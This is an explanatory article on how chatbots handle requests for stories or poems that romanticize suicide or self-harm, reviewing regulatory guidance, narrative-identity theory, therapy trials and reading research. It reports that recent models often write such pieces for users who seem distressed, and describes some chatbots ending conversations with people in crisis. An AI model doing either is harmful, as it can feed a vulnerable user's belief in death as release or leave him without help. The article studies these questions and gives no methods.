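# When a chatbot helps write stories that romanticize self-harm: the evidence on harm, and on refusing

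## The requests in question and why they are hard to judge

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, software that learns to produce text from vast amounts of it. The chatbots write stories and poems on request, and they play characters for as long as the user wants. Some users ask for pieces about suicide or self-harm, and some of them want the death or injury to seem beautiful, peaceful or right. These users may be novelists, students, people in mourning, people who survived a crisis years ago, or people in one now.

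A chatbot can go wrong by giving a person who is thinking of suicide a well-made text in which death is the answer, or by turning away someone who has an ordinary artistic purpose or is using a poem to say what he could not say outright. Recent models often write the piece even when the user seems distressed, according to tests by the nonprofit Transluce that Axios reported in *Study* (2026). How bad that is depends on how such writing affects the people who take part in it and how refusing would affect them.

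### One poem in three settings

Suppose a user asks for a short poem that portrays the speaker's death as a gentle homecoming. The user gives no cause of death and wants no details about it.

In one setting, a novelist needs a poem by a character in her book. She types the request into a new chat as a single sentence and doesn't mention the book, so the chatbot has no other context.

In another, an adult sends the same sentence after two weeks of messages in which he has written that he can't sleep, has been giving his belongings away, and is a burden on his family. He has never written that he wants to die.

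In the last case, the sentence comes from a teenager's account with nothing in its history about mood, self-harm or suicide. The request could be for homework.

The requests are identical, and a competent model could answer each with the same poem. If that poem is harmless for the novelist but dangerous for the adult, the difference lies in who receives it and what he does with it, which nobody can tell from the poem itself. The speaker in the novelist's poem is an invented person, while the adult may be speaking as himself and may mean to leave the poem for his family as a goodbye. He may also be using it to try out a conversation he has not managed to have with anyone, in the safest form he can think of. The teenager could be in either position or in neither.

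### What the terms cover

Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without wanting to die, while suicide means deliberately killing oneself. British clinicians use "self-harm" in this wide sense. *Terms used in this guideline*, from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, defines it as intentional self-poisoning or injury "irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". European and Australian researchers mostly count suicide attempts as self-harm, according to the child mental health training site ACAMH Learn, while researchers in the United States and Canada tend to study "non-suicidal self-injury", which excludes both suicide attempts and self-poisoning. British figures for self-harm and American figures for self-injury therefore describe different groups of people.

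Self-injury and suicidal thinking overlap but are not the same. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a range that runs from injuring oneself to relieve acute emotional pain, with no wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, to planning and attempting suicide. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. Therapists also treat the two differently. They teach people who self-injure other ways to bear the emotion, and for suicidal thoughts they may draw up a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to call. A poem that presents scars as beautiful could therefore call for a different answer than one that presents death that way, even from a chatbot that had judged the user's state correctly.

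A story can depict suicide, by showing the act or its aftermath, without romanticizing it, which means presenting it as beautiful, noble, peaceful or a solution. Guidance for writers draws roughly the same line. In *How to Write About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the novelist Blackman (2020) summarizes a factsheet that the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, produced with the helpline charity Samaritans. It advises writers to steer clear, where they can, of plots in which suicide sets a character free or an attempt makes the people around him regret how they behaved. *Guidance on content harmful to children*, which Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote for online services that children use, treats romanticizing suicide as a way of encouraging it, whether or not anyone intended encouragement. Its examples include content that portrays suicide as a positive way to end distress,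 or as inevitable.

Whether the homecoming poem crosses that line depends on whether the death is a suicide, which the request doesn't say. The poem appears to give the speaker release, which the factsheet warns against, but the speaker could be a woman of ninety who dies in her own bed, and then the poem would resemble many hymns. Ofcom expressly exempts a similar case, a post expressing the hope that someone who died by suicide is in a better place. A mourner's poem about a brother who has gone home would probably be acceptable for the same reason. The same image probably would not be if a living speaker looks forward to the journey and means to bring it about. In the adult's case, two weeks of messages suggest whether the poem is about suicide, but nothing in the novelist's case does.

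People can also encounter such a text in several ways. A reader receives a finished text by a stranger, usually written for many readers. Someone who writes alone chooses every word and may show the text to nobody. In co-creation, the user and the model take turns shaping a story, poem or role-play. The adult might ask for a first draft, then a calmer one, then one that includes his street and his dog. After a few rounds, he has a poem that fits only him and is better than he could have written alone. Role-play is more interactive still, because the model replies as another character.

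A user who asks for a single poem is doing something between reading and co-writing, since they supply an idea and read the rest. Researchers had studied readers and solitary writers for decades before anyone could co-write with a chatbot, and findings about one of these activities may not apply to another.

### Harmful meaning and harmful information

If the poem does harm, it does so through its message, for example that death is a place where someone is waiting, or that the tired are right to go. This differs from most people's first worry about chatbots and suicide, which is that a model will explain how to do it. The poem contains no practical information in any of the three settings, so a filter that searched it for methods would find nothing.

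People who write guidance on the subject have long treated the two dangers separately. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a handbook for journalists, has one rule against describing the method and another against language that romanticizes suicide or presents it as a viable solution to problems. Ofcom defines "provides instructions for" separately from "encourages" and "promotes", and reserves the first term for a description detailed enough to copy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, writes that by default the model should give no instructions for suicide, but should help an adult who wants a fictional story that depicts one.

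Information is the easier of the two to handle. An editor can remove the method from a novel without losing the story, and according to the factsheet that Blackman summarizes, writers need to do little more than keep the method vague. Meaning is harder to remove because it can be the whole point of a piece, as the homecoming is in the homecoming poem. Information also stays much the same for every reader, while meaning varies. A nurse at the end of a shift and a man who has given away his winter coat will read a line about rest differently. A company can therefore write a fairly firm rule about methods and apply it to everyone, but to judge meaning it needs some idea of who is asking.

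### What a chatbot has to go on

Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five levels at which a company can look for signs of risk: the single message, the whole conversation, a series of conversations, the account, and signals from outside the product. Every major chatbot they examined has at least some filter for particular words or phrases in single messages, but the poem request contains none of the obvious ones.

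The adult's case depends on the next two levels. A vulnerability signal is anything in the conversation, the account or the stored memory that raises the probability that a user is at risk, and he has given several. Giving away belongings is a familiar warning sign. His remark about being a burden is less obvious, but it matches what psychologists call perceived burdensomeness, which, according to the interpersonal theory of suicide, can lead to a desire to die when combined with a feeling of not belonging. A person who read all two weeks of messages would probably be worried by the end, but a system that judges each message separately might find no reason for concern.

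Whether the model has access to the adult's earlier messages also depends on the software and how he uses it. If he wrote everything in one long chat, the model may still have those messages. If he opened a new chat each night, it has them only if the product stores memories across chats, he has left that feature on, and the software saved the relevant lines. Otherwise the model has only his one-sentence request, just as it does with the novelist.

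The account level matters most for the teenager. OpenAI applies extra protections to users who state at sign-up that they are under 18, and it has also introduced a system that predicts age. Altman said in September 2025 that the planned system would estimate age from how a person uses ChatGPT and, when in doubt, treat the person as a minor. "A teenager's account" therefore means an account that the software classifies as a teenager's. Some adults will be misclassified as teenagers. Some teenagers will give a false age and, if the system misses them, look like the novelist.

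The best predictor of suicide is past behaviour, above all earlier attempts and self-injury, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to that history. A text chat also leaves out the user's face and voice, and it doesn't show whether his sister is in the next room or what he does after he closes the laptop. If the teenager has disclosed no suicidal thoughts, that is only weak evidence that he has none, because some people hide them for fear of a forced stay in hospital.

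Better data would help only up to a point, because even clinicians who know a patient's history and see him in person predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even if the chatbot reads the adult's messages correctly, it can only place him in a group in which most people will live. His risk is reason enough for care, but it doesn't settle how the chatbot should handle the poem.

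### The possible responses

Public argument tends to treat the choice as one between writing the poem and refusing it. A chatbot has at least six options.

| Response | What it would look like with the poem |
|---|---|
| Write as asked | The user gets the poem and nothing else. |
| Write with changes | The poem keeps its tone, but the speaker is very old, or stops at the door and turns back. |
| Ask first | The chatbot asks who the speaker is, or asks the user directly about thoughts of suicide. |
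| Write and redirect | The poem comes with a pointer to a helpline, a clinician or a person the user trusts. |
| Refuse and stay | The chatbot declines the poem and goes on talking, perhaps with an offer to write something else. |
| Refuse and end | The chatbot declines, possibly gives a helpline number, and closes the conversation. |

Refusal here means declining to write the requested piece, with or without offering an alternative. Redirection means pointing the user to human help, and it can accompany any of the six. The model does not control all redirection. Anthropic runs a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which can display a crisis banner whatever the model has written. A user may therefore see a tender poem under a hotline number and have to work out which was meant for him. OpenAI passes parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress to a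 different kind of model, which reasons at more length before it answers, according to the company's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

Companies differ in how much they offer besides a crisis line number. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared published policies in February 2026, nearly all the large developers provided crisis resources. OpenAI described grounding exercises, which steer a distressed person's attention to his surroundings. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, Google's approach for Gemini was to redirect a user whose message looked like a probable case of suicide or self-harm, without continuing the conversation. They argue that a chatbot that cuts off a person in crisis has in effect abandoned him, and that this may itself be a harm.

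A chatbot that writes the first draft for the adult will also have to decide again when he asks for the calmer one, and by then it may have more information. Asking first therefore has some appeal. A question would take the novelist ten seconds to answer and might bring out something that two weeks of hints had not, but it might also teach the teenager to say less next time.

### The cost of a general ban

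A company could avoid most of these difficulties by having its models refuse anything in which suicide or self-harm appears, but that rule would exclude much of literature. Romeo and Juliet both kill themselves, and so does Anna Karenina. Emily Dickinson portrayed Death as a courteous companion in a carriage. Researchers named the harmful effect of suicide stories after Goethe's Werther and the protective effect after Papageno in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Writers return to the subject because people die this way and leave others who need to make sense of it, and because a reader may have wanted to stop living and never seen that experience written down.

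Even the organizations with the most reason to be cautious have not asked writers to avoid suicide and self-harm. Samaritans says its *Guidance for depictions of suicide and self-harm in literature* is meant to help authors avoid harmful content, and that it does not want to deter them from the topic. Its partner, the Society of Authors, recalls in *Safe and informed* that it was apprehensive when Samaritans proposed the project, because it never tells writers what to write. It could see the case for rules in journalism, where millions may read about a real person's suicide within hours of the death, whereas a novel reaches readers more slowly and its characters are fictional.

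For self-harm short of suicide, the complaint is instead that writers portray it too rarely. Campaigners who produced writing resources on the subject suspect that authors avoid it out of anxiety, and think that more thoughtful portrayals could help people feel less alone (*New resources designed to prevent cruel and inaccurate representation of self-harm*, *Phys.org*, 2022). A chatbot that refused the whole subject would add to that shortage and turn away people who want to write about their own recovery.

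A ban only on romanticizing self-harm would still allow most of this writing. Ofcom takes a similar position for services that children use. It acknowledges freedom of expression but makes no artistic exemption for a poem or story that meets its definition of suicide content. If the narrower ban applied to every user, the novelist still couldn't get help with her poem. Her readers may not understand why nobody could talk her character out of it unless he believes in the homecoming completely.

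## Theory: how the stories people tell about themselves shape who they become

The novelist wants her character to believe in the homecoming completely. The worry about the adult who has been giving his belongings away is that working on the poem will help him come to believe in it himself. Two groups of researchers have studied how a person's own story might affect him in this way. Therapists have tried to help people by changing the stories they live by, and suicide researchers have argued that a certain kind of life story precedes a crisis.

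### One event, two stories

The psychologist Dan McAdams holds that, from adolescence on, people make sense of who they are by building a story out of their past, their present and the future they expect. He calls this story narrative identity. It leaves out most of what happened, and people keep revising it.

Suppose a violinist wins a seat in an orchestra at twenty-six, injures her wrist three years later, gives up the seat, and now teaches children. She could tell two different stories from these same facts. She could say that the day she joined was the happiest of her life, that the injury spoiled everything, and that she now spends her afternoons listening to eight-year-olds play scales. McAdams calls this a contamination sequence, in which a good scene turns bad and the bad outcome ruins what came before. Or she could say that losing the seat was terrible, but that she took on a pupil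 because she needed the money and turned out to be a better teacher than she had ever been a player. This is a redemption sequence, in which a bad scene leads to something good.

Researchers also look for agency, the extent to which the person in the story affects what happens to her. A story can be redemptive and still have little agency. The violinist's story would have little if a friend happened to need a teacher and offered her the job, and more if she called every school in the district until one hired her.

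In *Variation in narrative identity is associated with trajectories of mental health*, Adler, Turner and colleagues looked for themes in key scenes from the life stories of 89 adults in late midlife. They found that differences between the stories were associated with differences in how people's mental health changed over several years. This could simply mean that people who are doing badly tell gloomier stories.

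Jonathan Adler, a psychologist who has also worked with McAdams, had earlier tried to find out whether people's stories or their mental health change first. For *Living into the story* (2012), 47 adults wrote a personal narrative and completed a mental health measure before starting psychotherapy and after every session, over 12 assessment points. Adler coded the nearly 600 narratives for agency and for coherence, which is roughly how well the parts of a story fit together. Agency rose over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. Clients whose agency rose more also improved more, and the change in their stories came before the associated change in their mental health.

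We would expect that order if the stories helped clients improve, but it doesn't prove that they did. Everyone in the study was in therapy, and a good relationship with a therapist might change how a client writes within a week and how she feels within a month. A more active story could also be an early sign of recovery rather than a cause of it.

### Rewriting the story in therapy

Michael White and David Epston, who developed narrative therapy, went further and tried to change the stories people tell about themselves. They thought that a client often arrives with a "problem-saturated" story, one about little besides the problem, and that a therapist can help her build another from events the first one leaves out.

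The therapist first externalizes the problem by talking about it as something separate from the person. If the violinist calls herself a failure, the therapist might ask when Failure first turned up and what it has talked her out of since. Next the therapist looks for moments that don't fit the problem story, which White called unique outcomes. Perhaps she once stayed an hour late because a pupil wanted to get one phrase right, and realized on the way home that she hadn't thought about her wrist all afternoon.

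One afternoon isn't enough for a new life story, so in the re-authoring step the therapist asks for other moments like it, including much older ones, and asks what they suggest about what she values and what she might do next. Narrative therapists say the new story becomes "thicker" as these moments accumulate. Finally, she tells it to witnesses, such as her sister or someone who has had a similar problem, and they tell her what struck them. *Therapeutic comparison in psychological capital* lists this "outsider witnessing" among the therapy's techniques, along with documents such as letters that record the new story. *A systematic synthesis of narrative therapy treatment components* treats safety considerations as a separate category in treatments for eating disorders.

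Narrative therapy is popular, but researchers have seldom tested it against a good alternative. *Narrative Therapy vs. Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for moderate depression* (Lopes, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2014) compared it with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to question and test their gloomy interpretations. At a university clinic in Portugal, 34 depressed adults had narrative therapy and 29 had CBT, for up to 20 sessions. The main measure was a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 63.

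| Result | Narrative therapy | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score, everyone who started | 6.5 points | 15 points |
| Average fall in depression score, those who finished | 10.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Dropped out | 14 of 34 | 9 of 29 |

CBT did significantly better than narrative therapy among everyone who started treatment, even after adjustment for the CBT clients' somewhat higher initial scores. Among those who finished, the difference was not statistically significant, and the two therapies had similar results on a broader measure of distress. Lopes and colleagues suggest that starting on the life story straight away may take more mental effort than some depressed people can manage. Clients who completed narrative therapy did better than untreated people in other trials, but there was insufficient evidence of this for everyone who began it.

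The trial was small, and a secretary assigned clients alternately instead of at random. It also excluded anyone with severe suicidal thoughts, so it provides little evidence about someone in the adult's position. An earlier study by Vromans and Schweitzer, which Lopes and colleagues describe, found larger improvements among 47 clients but had no comparison group.

The evidence is better for life review, in which older people systematically review their memories and look for meaning in them. *Life review therapy for older adults with moderate depressive symptomatology* (Korte, Bohlmeijer and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 202 people to either life review combined with narrative therapy or their usual care. Participants in the therapy met in groups of four to six for eight two-hour sessions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Afterwards they had fewer depressive symptoms than the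 comparison group, by 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a moderate effect. Three months later the difference was 0.5. *In search of the best evidence for life review therapy* pooled eleven randomized trials and also found a moderate effect after excluding two outliers.

Sixteen hours in a small group gives people company as well as a new story, and a comparison with usual care can't separate their effects. Westerhof, Bohlmeijer and colleagues, in *Improvement in personal meaning mediates the effects of a life review intervention*, came somewhat closer to identifying the mechanism. Their comparison group watched a video about growing older, and a gain in personal meaning statistically accounted for at least part of life review's effect on depression.

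Other research reports far larger effects, but these are hard to trust. *Effectiveness of narrative therapy for depressive symptoms in adults with somatic disorders*, a meta-analysis covering 4,879 people with physical illnesses, reports an effect of 1.64 standard deviations. Most of the studies were Chinese, only two examined patients with depression, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. The effect is probably this large more because the studies were weak than because the treatment is exceptional.

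Some therapists use storytelling with people who have recently tried to kill themselves. In ASSIP, a Swiss programme of three sessions followed by two years of personal letters, patients begin by telling the story of their attempt in their own words. Gysin-Maillart, Schwab and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide*, randomly assigned 120 patients to usual treatment with or without the programme. *Cost-effectiveness of a Brief Structured Intervention Program*, a later analysis of the trial, reports 5 further attempts among 59 people in the programme and 41 among 53 in the comparison group.

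A Finnish trial by Arvilommi, Valkonen and colleagues, *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program*, was less encouraging. It compared ASSIP with crisis counselling. Within two years, 29% of the ASSIP patients and 35% of the counselling patients had attempted suicide again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps any good brief contact helps and telling the story adds little. Still, neither result suggests that telling a true story about one's own suicidal crisis is dangerous when a clinician is listening. Lohani notes in *Collaboration matters* that clinicians ask for that story in several established treatments for suicidal people.

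### When the story has no future

The psychiatrist Igor Galynker starts with the stories of people who may be about to attempt suicide. His narrative-crisis model has four stages, according to Psychiatric Times' *Narrative Crisis Model* (2026). First, a person has lasting vulnerabilities, such as childhood trauma, an earlier attempt or perfectionism. A stressful event follows, such as a final romantic rejection or the collapse of a career. In the third stage, which Galynker calls the suicidal narrative and which may last for months, the person comes to see himself as defeated, humiliated, alone and a burden, and can no longer imagine a future. If this narrative becomes intense enough, it leads to the suicide crisis syndrome, an acute state that develops within hours or days, in which the person feels trapped and desperate to escape.

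The violinist's contamination story is sad but not yet a suicidal narrative. It would come closer if she decided that the orchestra had been the only life worth having, that everyone had watched her fail, and that her family was worn out from looking after her.

The model would help anyone who has to judge risk from a conversation, because it doesn't depend on the person admitting to suicidal thoughts. About 60% to 75% of people who die by suicide deny such thoughts at their last contact with a clinician, according to Psychiatric Times. If Galynker is right, a chatbot should take the adult's remark about being a burden seriously even if the adult says nothing more direct.

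The evidence for the suicidal narrative comes mainly from a questionnaire, the Suicide Narrative Inventory. Cohen, Gorman and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Suicidal Narrative and Its Relationship to the Suicide Crisis Syndrome* and gave it to 289 psychiatric outpatients. It combines six known risk factors, and the answers fell into two unrelated groups. Patients who scored high on the first group, which covered feeling like a burden, not belonging, defeat and humiliation, had more severe crisis symptoms and more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The second group, which covered whether people could let go of goals they couldn't reach and take up new ones, correlated with nothing else in the study.

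The ability to give up one future and imagine another seems like the most story-like part of the suicidal narrative, but it didn't predict suicidal thoughts, which is awkward for the theory. Painful beliefs about other people did predict them, but researchers already knew that these beliefs were risk factors. The inventory also doesn't collect stories, so a patient could score high on it without ever having connected his beliefs into a plot.

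Researchers have since followed patients over time. *How do distal and proximal risk factors combine to predict suicidal ideation* (Bloch-Elkouby, Gorman and colleagues, 2020) studied 223 psychiatric inpatients. Each stage of the model predicted the next, and the model explained 10.8% of the variation in suicidal thoughts and 40.7% of the variation in attempts a month later. The figure for attempts is uncertain, because only 85 patients had complete data and few of them can have attempted suicide within a month. In *The Narrative-Crisis Model of suicide*, Cohen, Mokhtar and colleagues followed 524 patients for one to two months and found support for the full sequence and most of its individual paths.

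Galynker co-authored all three studies, so independent tests would be valuable. Research on the acute stage is more extensive, but Melzer (2024), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, found that 18 of the 21 articles in a systematic review came from the United States, and they covered high-risk adult patients. The same patterns may not appear in a teenager's messages to a chatbot.

### Re-authoring in reverse

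The central hypothesis about co-writing and harm is that if a therapist can help someone build a more liveable story from events he had overlooked, a co-writer might help him build one in which death is the fitting end. This is inferred from studies of therapy and of suicidal narratives, none of which tested it.

The adult's requests resemble the steps of narrative therapy. When he asks for his street and his dog, he thickens the story. When the chatbot makes the second draft calmer, it may leave out details that might have given the speaker a reason to stay, such as a phone that rings as the speaker is leaving. A narrative therapist would have asked who was calling. The chatbot also acts as a kind of witness, since it responds to every draft, probably with approval.

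The homecoming poem isn't much like the bleak story in Galynker's model, though. Its speaker is tired, but she isn't humiliated or defeated, and she ends up at home. In McAdams's terms this is a redemption sequence, because suffering leads to something good, and if she decides for herself to leave, the story may also have plenty of agency. The features that are associated with better mental health in ordinary life stories could therefore make a story about suicide more attractive. A company that trained its chatbot to steer users towards hope and agency would need to specify that the hope has to be for something in this life.

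There are good reasons to doubt that the reversal works this neatly. Narrative therapy takes weeks or months and its effects are modest or uncertain, so one poem on one evening might have no measurable effect. It is also unclear whether the new story is what helps in therapy. If the benefit comes mostly from a kind person's attention, then a sad poem isn't the opposite of the treatment. On the other hand, someone who already half believes that his family would be better off without him may need much less persuading than someone trying to give that belief up.

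The same theory can also predict relief. Externalizing a problem means putting it where the person can look at it, such as in a poem. If the adult writes about a speaker who longs to go home, he may be able to see the longing as something he feels at times, not the whole of who he is. Westerhof and Bohlmeijer (2012) argue in *Life Stories and Mental Health* that identifying too much or too little with one's experiences underlies mental health problems. On that view, whether the writing brings relief depends largely on whether the drafts move the speaker further from the adult or closer to him, and the street and the dog move her closer.

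### People who don't live by a story

In his 2004 essay "Against Narrativity", the British philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, or that everyone should. He describes himself as "Episodic". He knows he has a past, but he has little sense that the self he is now was there in it or will be there in the future. He calls people who do have that sense "Diachronic". Strawson thinks that an Episodic life can be as good as any other, and that people who keep retelling their lives may come to understand them less accurately.

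It is hard to answer Strawson with the studies of narrative identity, because the researchers asked people to write stories. Adler's clients wrote nearly 600 on request, so we can't tell whether they would otherwise have thought of their lives as stories. If Strawson is right, the hypothesis about co-writing applies only to some users. A study that averaged across all users might then miss a serious effect on the people most inclined to see their lives as stories, who may also be the most likely to ask for a poem about their own death.

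Strawson's objection is a reason to doubt one explanation of how a poem that romanticizes self-harm could do harm, but other explanations remain. A person can believe that he is a burden without having any story of his life as a whole, and beliefs of this kind predicted suicidal thoughts among Cohen's outpatients. A poem might strengthen that belief, or briefly make death less frightening, even in someone as Episodic as Strawson.

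### Make-believe with a partner

A more common reassurance is that people who read or write about a fictional death know that it isn't happening. The philosopher Kendall Walton compared fiction to children's games of make-believe, in which a cup can serve as a stethoscope. A novel is also a prop, which prompts readers to imagine certain things as true. Viewers can feel something very like fear at a film about snakes without believing there is a snake in the room, and readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* can't warn its hero about what is coming.

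In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) apply this account to chatbots. They argue that people who grow attached to a chatbot usually know what it is and are playing a game of make-believe in which its text is the prop. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said that she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Unlike a novel, a chatbot replies, so users make up the fictional world together with it and can bring in as much of their own lives as they like.

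The paper compares three kinds of fiction in four respects.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's control | Complete over the text, almost none after publication | Sets the rules and can update the game | Partial over each reply, but continuing after release |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Adapts to each user |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Chooses within the rules | Helps to create it |
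| Experience | In sittings, with natural stopping points | Varies, usually with clear ways in and out | Available at any time, with no natural end |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that chatbots offer "leaky" fiction, in which the barrier between the story and the user's life is weak by design. Chatbots remember earlier conversations, flatter their users and appear in the same sort of window as messages from friends. The researchers think most users will probably still keep story and life apart, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments may find it harder. Companies have less control over the words than a novelist does, but they can watch for patterns of harm and change the product afterwards. The researchers therefore assign more responsibility to companies than to novelists.

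The homecoming poem falls between a novel and a companion chatbot. The adult surely knows that it is a poem, with a speaker and a last line, so he has some of a reader's distance from it. But he reads it in the same window where he wrote about his sleepless nights, and he can ask for changes until only the ending is invented. Voinea and colleagues recommend various forms of notice that the chatbot's words are made up. Such a notice might help someone who had begun to think of a character as a real friend. It would do less for the adult, who knows what the chatbot is and may still find that the poem describes him accurately.

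The paper is a philosophical argument, and its evidence about users comes largely from news reports and interviews. Voinea and colleagues think it plausible that fiction has longer-term effects on how people see themselves, but they leave that question, the most important one for the adult, to future research.

### Which came first

Suppose researchers found that people who co-write poems like this one attempt suicide more often than other chatbot users. Three explanations would fit that finding. The poems might have contributed to the attempts. Or people already close to an attempt might be more likely to ask for such poems, in which case refusing every request would not change the number of attempts. Or writing might also have been helping some of those people avoid an attempt, in which case refusing could raise the number.

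Following people over time, as Adler did, would only partly help. Researchers could measure how trapped or burdensome a user felt before he asked for the poem and again the next day. But if he felt worse, he might have been getting worse anyway, and the request could have been the first visible sign.

A randomized trial would settle the matter, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal people to write about death as a homecoming. Researchers could instead ask low-risk volunteers to co-write either that kind of poem or one in which the speaker chooses to live, then compare how the two groups felt about death. Even a clear result would not show how writing the first poem would affect someone who has already begun giving away belongings in preparation for suicide. Existing trials have at least included people in distress, but they tested reading or writing without a collaborator.

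## Trials: what reading and writing do to people in distress

Therapists have recommended books to depressed people for decades, and since the 1980s psychologists have asked volunteers in more than two hundred studies to write about their own lives, often about their worst experiences. The adult who asks for the homecoming poem does some of both, since he reads what the chatbot gives him and writes, if only to say what he wants changed. None of these studies reproduces his situation, but they give some idea of how strongly a text can affect people and who is most likely to be affected.

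### Self-help books

Bibliotherapy is the use of reading to improve mental health. Most of the evidence for it comes from self-help manuals, which usually take the reader through CBT exercises. *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms*, a systematic review, describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials that compared bibliotherapy with waiting for treatment, usually in people with mild to moderate depression. After an average of seven weeks, the readers were less depressed than the people still waiting, by 0.77 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reader had milder symptoms than about 78% of the waiting group.

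Three older reviews found effect sizes of 0.57, 0.74 and 0.82 for depression, according to *The effectiveness of self help technologies for emotional problems in adolescents*. Six trials of one popular manual, *Feeling Good*, found an effect size of 1.36, but they were small and of limited quality.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit. People on a waiting list know that help is coming and may put off doing anything about their mood until it does, which makes any treatment look better by comparison. Four trials compared books with individual therapy instead and found no significant difference, though trials that small could easily miss a real one. For people over 65, *Psychological Treatment of Depression in People Aged 65 Years and Over* pooled two trials with inconsistent results and rated the evidence very low in quality.

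A self-help manual presumably works by getting readers to do things, unlike a poem, but it can also contain stories. *Literary reading and eating disorders* (Troscianko, 2018) points out that the manual used most often in eating-disorder research includes many vignettes, presumably invented, written from a sufferer's point of view. Researchers treated the book as a cheap substitute for a therapist and ignored how these stories might affect readers.

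### Novels and poems

Some therapists recommend novels, stories and poems, a practice called creative bibliotherapy. It has enthusiastic supporters, but few trials have tested it. *The impact of school-based creative bibliotherapy interventions*, the plan for a review of school programmes, found two earlier reviews. Montgomery and Maunders examined eight randomized trials with children and concluded that the reading had a small to moderate positive effect on their behaviour. Glavin and Montgomery looked for trials with people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and rejected all 13 candidates because their designs were weak.

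Even the children's trials don't isolate the effect of literature. Montgomery and Maunders noticed that every programme followed the steps of CBT to some extent, so a child who improved may have benefited from the exercises around the story.

Carney and Robertson (2022), in *Five studies evaluating the impact on mental health and mood*, tried to separate the ways people encounter fiction. In one study, they asked 148 people to recall a novel they had read, often a Victorian one, and describe their state of mind before and after reading it. People remembered feeling better afterwards, but the study had no comparison group, and few people can say with confidence how anxious they were before they started a particular novel. Across all five studies, Carney and Robertson concluded that fiction can improve mood once people have had time to digest it, but that exposure alone has no immediate effect.

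That is mildly reassuring about a single poem on one evening, but less so about a poem that the adult saves and rereads every night for a month.

Advocates of creative bibliotherapy usually explain it in three steps. The reader identifies with a character, gains insight into his own problem through the character's, and then learns from how the character solves it. On this theory, the best book for a patient has a main character very like him and a realistic, happy ending. The homecoming poem would meet the requirement of likeness once it included the adult's street and his dog.

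### When the book is about the reader's own illness

Troscianko and Beat, Britain's leading eating-disorder charity, surveyed 885 people online to learn whether people with eating disorders find such books helpful. Nearly all the respondents were women, and their average age was 28. Of the 773 who reported having had an eating disorder, 69% had looked for a book to help with it, and 36% had found one that did.

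Around 400 of them rated how much each type of book had helped or harmed them.

| Type of book | Found it helpful | Found it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help about eating disorders | 87% | 51% |
| Memoir or biography about eating disorders | 77% | 73% |
| Other nonfiction | 53% | 35% |
| Fiction about eating disorders | 50% | 64% |
| Other fiction | 44% | 32% |

Memoirs were both the second most helpful type and the most harmful. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least about half must have found memoirs both helpful and harmful, perhaps at different stages of the illness. This table would therefore be little help to a company trying to sort texts into safe and dangerous ones.

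Troscianko then asked people to rate how fiction about eating disorders affected them, and how their favourite kind of other fiction did, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). For mood, the averages were −1.3 for fiction about eating disorders and +1.1 for the other kind. On average, people also said that fiction about eating disorders worsened their self-esteem and feelings about their bodies, while other fiction made little difference to either. Of the 365 people who had read fiction about eating disorders, 243 said it had made their eating and exercise habits worse, including 59 who said much worse.

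This is close to the opposite of what the three-step theory predicts. Readers did identify with the characters, but often by competing with them, and came away feeling they weren't ill enough. Many also read selectively. One woman in recovery wrote, "Reading the Hobbit, of course, just makes one want food." Another respondent said she didn't really blame the authors, because her illness filtered out the suffering in a book and kept the control and success. So even when an author includes plenty of misery as a warning, a reader can find only encouragement in the story.

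Eighteen people volunteered that they had deliberately looked for books that would make their disorder worse, which Troscianko calls self-triggering. She hadn't asked about this, so the true number could be much higher. Some people who ask a chatbot for a beautiful poem about self-harm may be doing the same thing, and they would be the users most satisfied with a model that writes whatever they request.

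The survey has serious limits. People reported what they believed books had done to them, sometimes years earlier, and those who were most ill may have been most drawn to books about the illness. Only about 30 respondents without an eating disorder had read such fiction, so the comparison with healthy readers is weak. The findings also may not apply to suicidal crises, because someone with an eating disorder can act on what a novel describes at every meal, whereas most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

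### Healthy readers and vulnerable ones

Experiments so far look less alarming than the survey. *Reading Disorders*, an essay on anorexia memoirs, describes a 2006 study in which healthy college women read one of the most notorious. Their attitudes to eating didn't change on any of three measures. Patients have said very different things about the same book. The study and the patients could both be right if people who are already vulnerable remember different passages and draw different lessons from them.

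If so, a trial of the homecoming poem with low-risk volunteers could find no effect even if the poem was dangerous for the adult.

Troscianko later tested whether a memoir she had written about her own anorexia and recovery was harmful before publishing it. *Ethics-testing an eating disorder recovery memoir* (Troscianko, Riestra-Camacho and Carney, 2024) reports results for 64 people with eating disorders, who read either the memoir or an unrelated book about Zen over about two weeks. The researchers told the university's ethics board in advance how large a worsening on the main questionnaire would stop publication. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and Troscianko decided to publish.

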